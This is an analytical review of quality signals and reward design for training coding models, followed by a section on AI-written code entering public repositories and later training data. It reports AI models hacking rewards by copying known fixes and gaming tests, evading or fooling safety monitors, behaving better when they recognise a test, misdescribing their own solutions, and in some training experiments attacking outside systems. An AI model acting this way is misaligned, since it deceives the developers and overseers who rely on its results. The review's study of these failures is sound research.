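Kadam's paper is a single-author preprint by an employee of Cerby, which funded it, and it needs independent replication. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies for the review, extracted their results and graded the code, and it was also one of the tested models. The second judge and the human raters reduce the risk of bias, but the raters were Kadam's colleagues. Kadam also measured maintainability on all programs, including those that didn't work, so a technique that produced short, broken programs might look better than it was.

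### Sixty-six published methods

Kadam then compared 66 methods from the literature on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Kadam chose the most cited methods of each type and recent ones with the largest reported gains. Before the comparison, Kadam checked 52 of the methods against a result from each method's original paper and came within 5% of that result for 48.

Compared with a single attempt, 51 of the 66 methods improved everything they were designed to improve. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, only one method, CodeChain, was clearly better on its main target, while 22 were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. CodeChain has a model revise its programs by reusing the best parts of earlier attempts. With 66 comparisons at this confidence level, one or two clear improvements would be likely by chance alone.

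This is a demanding comparison for methods that train a model, since most of them need only one call after training. Seven of the ten trained models in this group beat a single attempt on all their targets. Three beat best-of-n at two calls, and none beat it at four. Training can therefore give a model some of the benefit of selection, but in these experiments it helped only about as much as one extra sample.

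Results also depended on how close the measure was to the score that the method optimized. Of 29 methods for secure code, 23 had fewer warnings from a rule-based security analyzer than best-of-n did. Only 6 produced a larger share of programs that worked and withstood security tests. All 22 methods for faster code reduced running time compared with a single attempt, but running time varies by around 12% between runs of the same program. The number of instructions that the processor carries out varies far less, and only 9 of the 22 methods reduced it.

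The choice of model mattered about as much as any technique. Across 13 models available in October 2026, those that solved more contest problems also had fewer maintainability faults (a correlation of −0.96) and better grades from the judge. This doesn't fit the claim that models get worse at writing clean code as they get better at writing code that works. However, the sample compares models of different strength at one time and doesn't follow any line of models as it develops. It also includes three much weaker open models, which strengthen the correlation. Efficiency hardly rose with ability.

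### Learned scores for readability

Few researchers have trained code models on a learned score for readability. In Kadam's review, five studies used a reward model during training to improve readability or maintainability, while 16 used a static analyzer and 13 used another language model as a critic or judge.

One obstacle is that readability scores often disagree with human ratings. Kadam cites a study in which readability models trained on human-written code showed only a limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-written Java. In another study, language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Kadam's own judge did much better, correlating at 0.79 with the author's ratings and 0.72 with the average of two raters. The four models differed greatly in strength, which may have made good and bad code easier to tell apart.

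Learned scores also react to things that don't matter. In one study in the review, every judge tested changed its score after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments. In another, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. Length is a particular risk in training. Research on chat models found that a reward based only on answer length reproduced most of the improvement from human-feedback training. Longer programs also differ in complexity and number of comments, so a readability reward could mostly reward length. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for length.

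The same model may also supply both the training signal and the final grade. CodeUltraFeedback, one of the 66 methods, used GPT-3.5 to label its training data and to judge the results. As with REAL's reuse of its analyzer, this evaluation can't show whether the code improved or only scored better with that grader.

The evaluation of SecCodePRM is a better example of how to check a learned score. SecCodePRM is a reward model trained on labels from static analyzers, and it scores a program step by step as another model writes it. When it chose among several programs, its choices did better on a benchmark that runs security tests than the programs to which the code-writing model gave the highest probability. The benchmark is an independent measure because its tests weren't used to make the reward model's training labels. But the experiment selected among finished programs, so it doesn't show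 what would happen if a model trained against the same score for thousands of steps.

### Asking for improvement without a score

A loop can also run without a score, relying on the model's own idea of improvement. In *The highest quality codebase*, the programmer Gricha (2025) asked a model 200 times to improve the quality of one app, with no measure for deciding whether to keep a change or when to stop. One Hacker News reader compared this with everyday experience of Claude. The reader wrote that Claude often finds the cause of a particular error faster than a person would, but struggles to go beyond what a basic style checker would suggest when asked what could be better.

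This is one person's trial with one app, and the model didn't change between requests. More careful experiments have found that open-ended requests to improve code can do harm. In a study that Kadam cites, researchers had GPT-4o "improve" ten secure C and Java programs for 40 rounds. After five rounds, critical security vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%.

Feedback from a measurement doesn't help if it doesn't show the model which part of the program to change. When researchers gave CodeLlama-70B only the total time and memory its programs used, its revisions made the programs 51.9% slower, but when they gave it the figures for each line, its revisions made them 9.6% faster.

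### Rewards that held up

The designs that avoided the worst failures all combined quality with correctness. REAL averages the two, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A stricter rule requires both. A third gives half the reward for passing all tests and the other half only if the passing program also has no faults. The table gives the reward for four programs under each rule, with α set to 0.5 for the average.

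| Program | Average | Both required | Tests first, then quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing, no faults | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 80% of tests, no faults | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes all tests, one fault | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Passes all tests, no faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average gives a program that does nothing the same reward as a working program with a single fault. REAL still worked because a program that was both correct and clean earned twice as much, and the models wrote such programs often enough to learn from them. But on a problem that the model can't solve, the average rewards it for clean code that fails. The other two rules give no reward for such code. The third rule also distinguishes a working program with a fault from one that doesn't work.

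Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend this last kind of design in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers. They would base the reward on tests where tests exist, and count softer judgments only after a program has passed. One of their examples is Posterior-GRPO, which scores the quality of a model's reasoning only if the resulting program works. The quality score then only distinguishes among correct answers, so it can't make up for a wrong one. FrontierCode's blockers apply the same principle to grading.

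Adding a quality score after the tests also helps in group-based training, where a group of programs that all pass would otherwise give no training signal. If half of them are clean, training makes those more likely and the others less likely. A model could therefore keep improving at writing code after it has learned to write code that works.

The same approach has also worked without training. In a study that Kadam describes, researchers showed GPT-4o the faults two analyzers found in its code, and discarded any revision that failed a test. Over ten rounds of revision, the share of programs with security warnings fell from 45% to 13%, while the share passing their tests rose from 37% to 47%.

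A test gate catches only the errors its tests cover. Kadam's analyzer loop had a gate, but the model's HumanEval+ score still fell because the example tests covered only part of what the programs had to do. A model can also pass by recognizing the tests and returning the expected answers, and an analyzer might well find no fault in such a program. Kadam cites a benchmark designed to detect this behavior, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

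There is less evidence for combining several quality measures. Combining them should make gaming harder, because a change that raises one score may lower another. But measures that miss the same problems don't correct each other. For example, a model learned to get high scores from all three judges on the panel. Kadam lists how best to combine quality scores as an open question. REAL and Kadam's reinforcement-learning version show that combining tests with an analyzer works, but neither tested whether adding a judge or a second kind of analyzer to the reward would help further.

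Kadam recommends at least one independent measure for each kind of quality. For an analyzer-based reward, this could be a judge model, human ratings or tests that attack the program. Kadam also advises reporting quality both for all programs and for only those that work, so that a rise in clean code that doesn't work would show up as a difference between the two.

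## What developers report from training coding agents

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models and short runs. Companies that sell coding models train much larger ones on real software tasks, so their reports show what happens at the scale used in practice. But these companies choose what to publish, rarely release everything others would need to repeat the work, and report many of their scores on private benchmarks.

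The most detailed report comes from the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. *The Verification Horizon* (Binghai Wang, Chenlong Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that a quality signal should be scalable, faithful and robust. A signal is scalable if it is practical to produce for every output in a training run. It is more faithful the more it reflects what the user wants. It is robust if it stays accurate on unusual outputs and when training optimizes a model against it.

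According to the team, most existing signals meet only two of these demands. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Judge models are scalable and more faithful, but a strong model can learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but can't keep up with training. This classification is rough, and Rajan's audit suggests that it overrates tests, because wrong patches passed them in many tasks.

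### Tests, a task filter and a monitor

The Qwen team used tests to verify repairs to existing software. An automated process turns pull requests from public projects into tasks like those in SWE-bench, but the tests don't always match the instructions. In one task the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for unrelated operators. In another, a correct program could pass only by reproducing a typo in a message.

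The team therefore had a judge model explore each task's code and decide whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. On tasks that people had labeled, the version that best judged whether the tests matched had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81 out of 100 on that question and 91 on clarity. Removing bad tasks before reinforcement learning improved results on two variants of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third. Bad tasks were also much more common among those that a model never solved, so a developer who assumes that unsolved tasks are merely hard may be training on broken ones.

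Even accurate tests examine only the finished code, so an agent can pass by finding the project's own fix and copying it. After the team removed the obvious sources of leaked answers, attempts that used a known shortcut passed less often than average for most types of shortcut. Attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution still passed more often, at 72% compared with 60% overall, though they made up only 4.3% of attempts.

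To discourage this, the team added a monitor that checks the record of an agent's actions against a list of suspicious patterns and lowers the reward when it finds a match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches recent attempts for new shortcuts, and recurring ones go on the list. The table shows the share of tasks the model passed with and without a shortcut the monitor recognized.

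| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Hacked passes, no monitor | Hacked passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

In its introduction, the team credits these averages to the task filter and the monitor together, but the comparison in the detailed results varies only the monitor. With the monitor, the total pass rate, which counts both clean and hacked passes, fell on all three benchmarks, from an average of 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who looked only at test results would therefore have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though it cheated.

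The model may not have become a better programmer, even though its clean pass rate rose by 20.3 points. Hacked passes count as failures in that rate, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. If it could have solved 71% of the tasks it hacked, that would account for the whole rise.

An audit at Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, suggests a figure of this size is plausible. Jain (2026), in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix. When Jain sealed off the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the restrictions had no effect on the other tasks, Opus could still solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved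 a fix.

A more serious weakness is that the team used the same monitor to shape the Qwen model's rewards and to count its clean passes. Any shortcut missing from the monitor's list is counted as clean, just as REAL's analyzer couldn't detect faults that it had failed to penalize. Testing both Qwen models in an environment like Jain's, where the answers are out of reach, would have provided an independent measure. The team also found that late in training without the monitor, the clean rate dropped sharply while the pass rate could stay high. The most pessimistic view of fixed scores predicts this divergence, but the evidence for it also depends on the monitor's count.

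### Judging web pages by using them

Tests can't show whether a web page looks right or is pleasant to use. The Qwen team first tried a judge model that graded screenshots and source code against a checklist averaging 26 items per page. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But when comparing two pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, which is low even if ties count as a third outcome. Developers can rely on averages over hundreds of pages when they compare finished models, but training rewards each page separately.

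Models trained against judges that saw only screenshots, or screenshots and code, learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. Research on prose had suggested that code judges might reward length, and these judges did so during training.

The team's second judge bases its score on what the page does. A model plans actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the results, and a judge model grades the recording and the code against the checklist. Training against this judge gave higher test scores while code length stayed stable.

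The team also used the judge as a filter, keeping the best of four attempts at each task and training a model on them. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. Repeated runs of the same model on that benchmark differed by up to 30 points, so the benchmark gain is only slightly larger than the noise. The human evaluation is better evidence because people, rather than the judge, gave the grades. But the team compared the trained model only with the version before training, not with a model trained on randomly chosen attempts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the judge's choices.

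### Users' reactions

People's replies to a coding assistant often show what they thought of its last answer. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between the company's senior engineers and an assistant, and had a judge model label each reply as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually just moved on to the next request.

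The team compared three ways of training on this material. The simplest imitates everything the assistant wrote. The second gives less weight to answers that users rejected. The third, Span-KTO, makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For each answer it computes

r = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

and compares r with its running average, z. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is

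approved answer: −S(β(r − z))

rejected answer: −S(β(z − r))

where S rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the model reacts. S flattens out at both ends, so the pressure fades once an answer's probability has moved far enough. The model simply imitates neutral answers.

Compared with plain imitation, Span-KTO raised the pass rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on a private benchmark. The comparison used the best saved version from each of three methods, which may overstate the results for all of them.

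Throwing away the rejected answers lowered the model's average score over three benchmarks to 37.2%, from 41.8% with plain imitation. Giving them half weight produced 35.1%, and a weight of 0.8 produced 44.4%. These results don't form a smooth curve, so chance probably played a part. They still suggest that a long answer with one fault contains a good deal of useful work, which is lost when a filter rejects the whole answer.

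The team describes users as the most faithful verifiers, but it used a judge model to interpret their replies and tests to measure the outcome. It also sorted complaints into six categories. The two largest were errors in carrying out the request (56.6%) and misunderstandings (21.1%). None of the categories covers code that works but is hard to maintain, which an engineer may not notice until months after the conversation.

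### An agent that inspects a whole project

The fourth verifier grades complete projects that a model writes from a description. Such a project would need hundreds of tests, and tests written in advance can't anticipate every design. The Qwen team instead had an agent turn the description into a checklist, examine and run the code, and give an overall score. To check the agent, the team compared its scores with the results of existing test suites on up to four versions of each of 104 projects.

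Early evaluators often read the code without running it, or tested single functions and missed that the program didn't start. Some repaired the code before grading it or excused failures. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the version with the best test results for 67.4% of projects, up from 57.9%. Adding still more rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

The team then used an evaluator to choose training data for a smaller model, which scored 11.41 on the test tasks before training. A strong in-house model wrote the projects and graded them. The table gives the smaller model's score as training went on.

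| Training data | Projects | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Chosen by the evaluator | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| All projects | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

Training on random projects added about 10 points, and using the evaluator to choose the same amount of data added another 1.91. Training on the full set, without the evaluator, gave the best result; the two smaller sets ran out at step 426. The full set's score moved by as much as 3.6 points between two checkpoints, so a difference of 1.91 is hard to distinguish from noise. Most of the improvement probably came from imitating a stronger model, so this is weak evidence about self-training.

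### Whether the verifier has to improve too

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the verifier must keep improving with it. Its experiments are consistent with this claim but don't establish it. The monitor experiment comes closest, because the monitor's list of patterns grew during training, but the team compared it only with using no monitor. A third run with the original list unchanged would have shown whether the updates mattered. The team improved the project evaluator against a fixed collection of projects, and lists an evaluator that changes with the model as future work.

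The team's theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. The team calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimization and cites Skalse and colleagues, but they stress that a hackable proxy often does no harm. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. That limit applies equally to updated and fixed verifiers, and a training signal only needs to be right about the programs the model writes.

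Jain's audit offers better evidence that a fixed check can become less reliable with newer models. Blocking access to the known answers changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point on each of the two benchmarks Jain tested, but it lowered the later Opus 4.8's score by 9.1 points on one and 14.1 on the other. The same tests had become a much poorer measure of programming skill within one line of models. The effect didn't grow in the same way across OpenAI's models, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. They do seem to cheat in more sophisticated ways. When the Qwen team blocked one route to the answers in an earlier project, agents looked for another.

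A verifier that keeps changing also needs a check that it still measures what people want. The Qwen team built its project evaluator because tests miss so much, but tuned it to agree with existing test suites. An evaluator that found a real fault the tests had missed would therefore have looked less accurate. The monitor has a similar problem because an agent proposes its new patterns. If a pattern matched honest work, the monitor would penalize that work in training and make the unmonitored model look worse than it was.

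User feedback is the only one of the four signals that would naturally supply new human verdicts as the model changes, but the team has so far used only stored conversations. The fixed examples that Iacob and colleagues used to choose each new evaluator offer another reference point, but they would need updating once a model became too capable for them.

OpenAI has reported a case, recounted by Rogero, in which a faulty reward signal went unnoticed. The company built a reward model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it began to mention them, and so did further models that OpenAI trained on some of their output. The fault was harmless and had nothing to do with code, but a self-training loop at a leading developer had amplified a systematic error across several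 models.

### Cheating that spreads

A bad reward can cause harm beyond bad code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

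Inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. A model that then cheats is following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for breaking them. Rogero adds that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and have found gaps in it, and that the Anthropic team recommends it only alongside other protections. Making the training tasks harder to exploit also helps.

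Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, repeated the idea at a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to get answers and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. The trained model behaved well where there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign of the research sabotage that the earlier study had reported. Ordinary behavioral checks would therefore probably have missed the problem.

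The researchers deliberately chose exploitable environments, so the experiment shows what a neglected training run could produce rather than what a typical one does. Still, it shows that a faulty code reward can do wider harm than Zhang found. Zhang's small models made the same scattered mistakes before and after training, and the harm was limited to the programs they wrote. A larger model that learns to make satisfying the grader its goal can keep that goal in other work.

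### How much the newest models cheat

Cheating also makes it harder to measure a model's capability. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes it half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

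Developers also publish cheating rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One test uses coding problems with no legitimate solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when told not to. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. The tests were separate from the training environments, so their results are more informative than a training score, but Anthropic ran them itself.

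Such figures sometimes change after publication. Anthropic (2025) corrected the Claude 4 system card's results for impossible coding tasks about three months after releasing the card. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI card gave too little detail about some evaluations and omitted even the number of test items for one of them.

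Outside tests avoid some of these problems but disagree with each other. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The same Opus model's rate was 11% on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit (IT Brew, *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*), and about 30% on a third, unfinished benchmark (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Cheating rates evidently depend on the tasks as well as the model, so developers can't assume that these rates apply to their own training runs.

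A low cheating rate may also mean that the model recognizes the test. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. When peralice first read the attempts marked as cheating, Fable's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong, but Fable had misdescribed its own solutions.

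METR had warned of this possibility in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was easy to see, and wrote that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. The Qwen team's 0.56% doesn't rule this out. The team's monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise than written reasoning, but penalizing the shortcuts it detects still favors both honest work and shortcuts it can't detect.

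## AI-written code in public repositories and later training data

Self-training also happens through a loop that no laboratory fully controls. Models write code, programmers publish much of it in public repositories on sites such as GitHub, and developers train later models on those repositories. A habit that one company's model learned from a faulty reward could reach another company's model this way.

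This loop has a rough filter, because programmers decide whether to keep what a model wrote, reviewers and maintainers may reject it, and users report faults. But nobody designed this filter to select training data, and many personal projects have no reviewer at all. Any damage should be slower than in most laboratory versions of the loop, because people edit the models' code and new material adds to the older human code instead of replacing it.

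Merging is a weak filter for style because it mainly selects code that works. Suppose maintainers merge 85% of clean working changes and 80% of cluttered ones. Each pass through the filter then multiplies the ratio of clean to cluttered changes by only 1.06, so doubling that ratio would take about 11 passes. Cluttered code also tends to be longer, which increases its share of the lines. The clean and cluttered functions for adding up unpaid invoices have 2 and 10 lines, so if programmers published equal numbers of both kinds, the cluttered kind would make up 83% of the lines.

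### How much code models write

Estimates of how much public code is AI-written depend on how researchers identify it. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier on Python functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed, and on AI-written counterparts. One model described each human function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), this method attributed 29% to 30% of the Python functions by US contributors on GitHub to AI by the end of 2024. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted the traces that coding tools leave in pull requests and found them in 17% of pull requests in AI-related repositories by the end of its study period. Counting traces misses code that a programmer pasted from a chat window, while a classifier can mistake human code for a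 model's.

Anthropic reports a much higher share for its own software. According to *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't show whether Claude was trained on that code, since a program can run a website or manage a training run without becoming training data. If Anthropic did train Claude on it, the effect would depend on how the company selected the code and how much other material it used.

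### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened to 806 open-source projects after they adopted Cursor's coding agent. Cursor users can store instructions for the agent in a file inside the project. The researchers dated each project's adoption to when such a file first appeared, between January 2024 and March 2025.

Adopters may differ from other projects, so comparing the two directly could mislead. The researchers matched adopters with 1,380 projects that had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months, but no sign of Cursor. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If an adopter's analyzer warnings rise from 100 to 150 while growth in similar projects implies a rise to 120, the estimated effect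 of Cursor is the increase from 120 to 150, or 25%. The table gives the average effects.

| Measure | Change after adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Analyzer warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this gain in speed disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high throughout the six months the researchers tracked.

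These two measures are totals for a whole project, so they tend to grow with it. In a second analysis that accounted more fully for project size and past activity, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity was about 9%. A maintainer has to deal with every warning, but if a project doubles in size and has twice as many warnings, the rate of faults in training data taken from it stays the same. The study therefore gives better evidence that Cursor made code more complex than that it made code more faulty. The paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at 25%, which conflicts with the 41.6% in its results.

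The design assumes that adopters would have followed the same path as the matched projects if they had not adopted Cursor. The two groups did follow similar paths beforehand, but that cannot rule out other changes at the time of adoption. For example, a team might adopt Cursor just as it starts an ambitious new feature, which would itself bring a burst of code and more complexity. The file also shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not how much the team used it. The effects on quality were larger in projects where the people who edited the file wrote at least 80% of the commits, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

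Projects in both groups may also have used other AI tools, and the researchers found possible signs of them in 382 of the projects that adopted Cursor. The study therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice, not the effect of using AI at all. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and the models they used are now old.

### Which faults stay in the code

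In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits that carried an explicit mark of one of five coding assistants, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). They ran static analyzers on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new problem was still in the project's latest version.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Together they introduced 484,366 problems, an average of 17.5 per commit. Nearly 90% of the problems were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or change. The most common was an error handler that catches every kind of failure, which can hide faults. In one project, Claude wrote a handler that silently ignored any failure to load a file.

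Of the problems that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. For problems more than nine months old, the share was 22.8%. This suggests that programmers fix or remove many problems early and leave the rest, though the older commits may have differed from the newer ones in other ways. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the pipeline's results by hand and found that about 14% of the reported problems weren't real, and that about 15% of the verdicts on whether a problem had survived were wrong.

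The same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues did not compare them with human-written commits because they had no reliable way to identify code written without AI. The study therefore can't show whether AI-written code is worse than human code or whether its faults last longer. Earlier research they cite found that smells in human code also tend to persist.

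The security faults may be more systematic than the smells. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) looked for AI-written code in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, which it attributes to shared models rather than shared maintainers. If a later model were trained on all these projects, its data would contain the same mistake many times, as it would if a verifier always accepted one kind of wrong program. The study also found that most AI-written code was routine, such as tests and code that connects other components, while people still wrote most of the core logic.

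Industry data also point to worse code. GitClear, which sells tools for measuring software development, analyzed 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. Two blog posts, tianpan.co's *The AI Code Feedback Loop* and techtrenches.dev's *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture*, report the results. The share of changes that reorganized existing code fell from 25% in 2021 to under 10% in 2024, and the share of new code that programmers revised within two weeks rose from 3.1% to 7.9%.

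The posts give different figures for copied code. One reports a fourfold increase, while the other reports a rise from 8.3% to 12.3% of changes and an eightfold rise in duplication, so they may be describing different measures. GitClear's figures come from its own customers and, as the posts report them, have no control group. They show that coding habits changed while AI tools were spreading, but not that the tools caused the change.

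### What a flat revert rate misses

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Because other things at the company changed too, the researchers' main estimate attributes a smaller increase to AI, to about 1.5 times the earlier output.

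The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-authored work. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

But programmers revert a change when they notice that it has broken something and undoing it is the easiest remedy. The revert rate doesn't count faults that they repair with a further change, or security holes that nobody has found. Clutter is even less likely to lead to a revert. The longer invoice function returns the right total, so nobody has an urgent reason to remove it, even if it slows down every later change. He, Agarwal and colleagues state that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. Their results therefore don't contradict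 the Cursor study, which measured complexity directly but in small open-source projects.

The company's reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when reviews are less thorough. If AI reviewers share the blind spots of the models that write the code, they will also miss the systematic errors that matter most for later training.

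Public projects have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review, and that outsiders' AI-assisted pull requests passed faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. In *Comprehension Audits*, the human review rate was about 80% for ordinary pull requests and typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. However, the rate was below 30% for contributors who run fleets of agents.

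### From repositories to training sets

The share of AI-written code in training data can differ from its share in public repositories because model developers choose which repositories to use, remove duplicates, filter files and decide how often to repeat each source. There appears to be no public measurement of the share in any leading model's training data.

Current models could have trained on a good deal of AI-written public code. Kadam collected the dates on which developers say their models' training data ends. These run from June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. DeepSeek, Qwen and two other Chinese developers gave no date in the sources Kadam checked. Olmo 3's training data is public, so it could be checked directly for AI-written code.

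An audit would still need a way to recognize AI-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used detectors to track its growth but had no human-labeled examples to check them against. Labels in a project's history can be wrong too. According to tianpan.co, after a default setting changed in April 2026, the code editor VS Code listed Microsoft's Copilot assistant as co-author of every commit.

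Developers also add model-written code on purpose. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training data that combines code from public repositories with synthetic examples of code review, rewriting and translation between programming languages. It reports that synthetic code usefully complements human-written code, particularly for smaller models, so code can be good training data even if a model wrote it. Developers choose what these synthetic examples should teach, whereas AI-written code collected from repositories reflects the habits of whichever model wrote it.

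Fixing a fault in a repository may not remove it from training data. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, describes an audit of a code collection that still contained old versions of 19,944 files whose newer versions fixed known security weaknesses. The survival rate in Liu's study could therefore understate how many faults reach a later model.

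### Whether it makes later models worse

No study seems to have shown that AI-written code in pretraining data makes later models write worse code. Experiments have tested only some of the steps by which this could happen. He, Zhang and colleagues say researchers still need to trace training code to its source and run controlled tests of its effects.

The best evidence concerns low-quality training code in general, whether people or models wrote it. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) set out to compare the same model trained on an ordinary collection of code and on a cleaned version. According to tianpan.co, which appears to be reporting that study's results, cleaning reduced the share of low-quality output from 5.85% to 2.16% without making the code less correct. The effect was smaller in a study covered in the review by He, Zhang and colleagues, where removing training examples with invalid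 syntax lowered the share of invalid output from 7.13% to 6.68%. These results make it plausible that cluttered AI code harms later models, but they don't show that AI-written code is worse than the human code it would displace.

Recursive experiments test harsher conditions than real training. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) trained each of ten generations of a code model on the previous generation's output, whereas a real training set also contains human code. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) is closer to real conditions because it mixes human and machine text and treats the origin of each text as unknown, but it studied prose rather than code.

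A direct test would be to train two models on the same amount of code, one on AI-written code from public repositories and the other on human code for similar tasks. People who didn't know which model was which could then judge the output. Training a third model on AI-written code that reviewers had examined closely would show how much the review helps.

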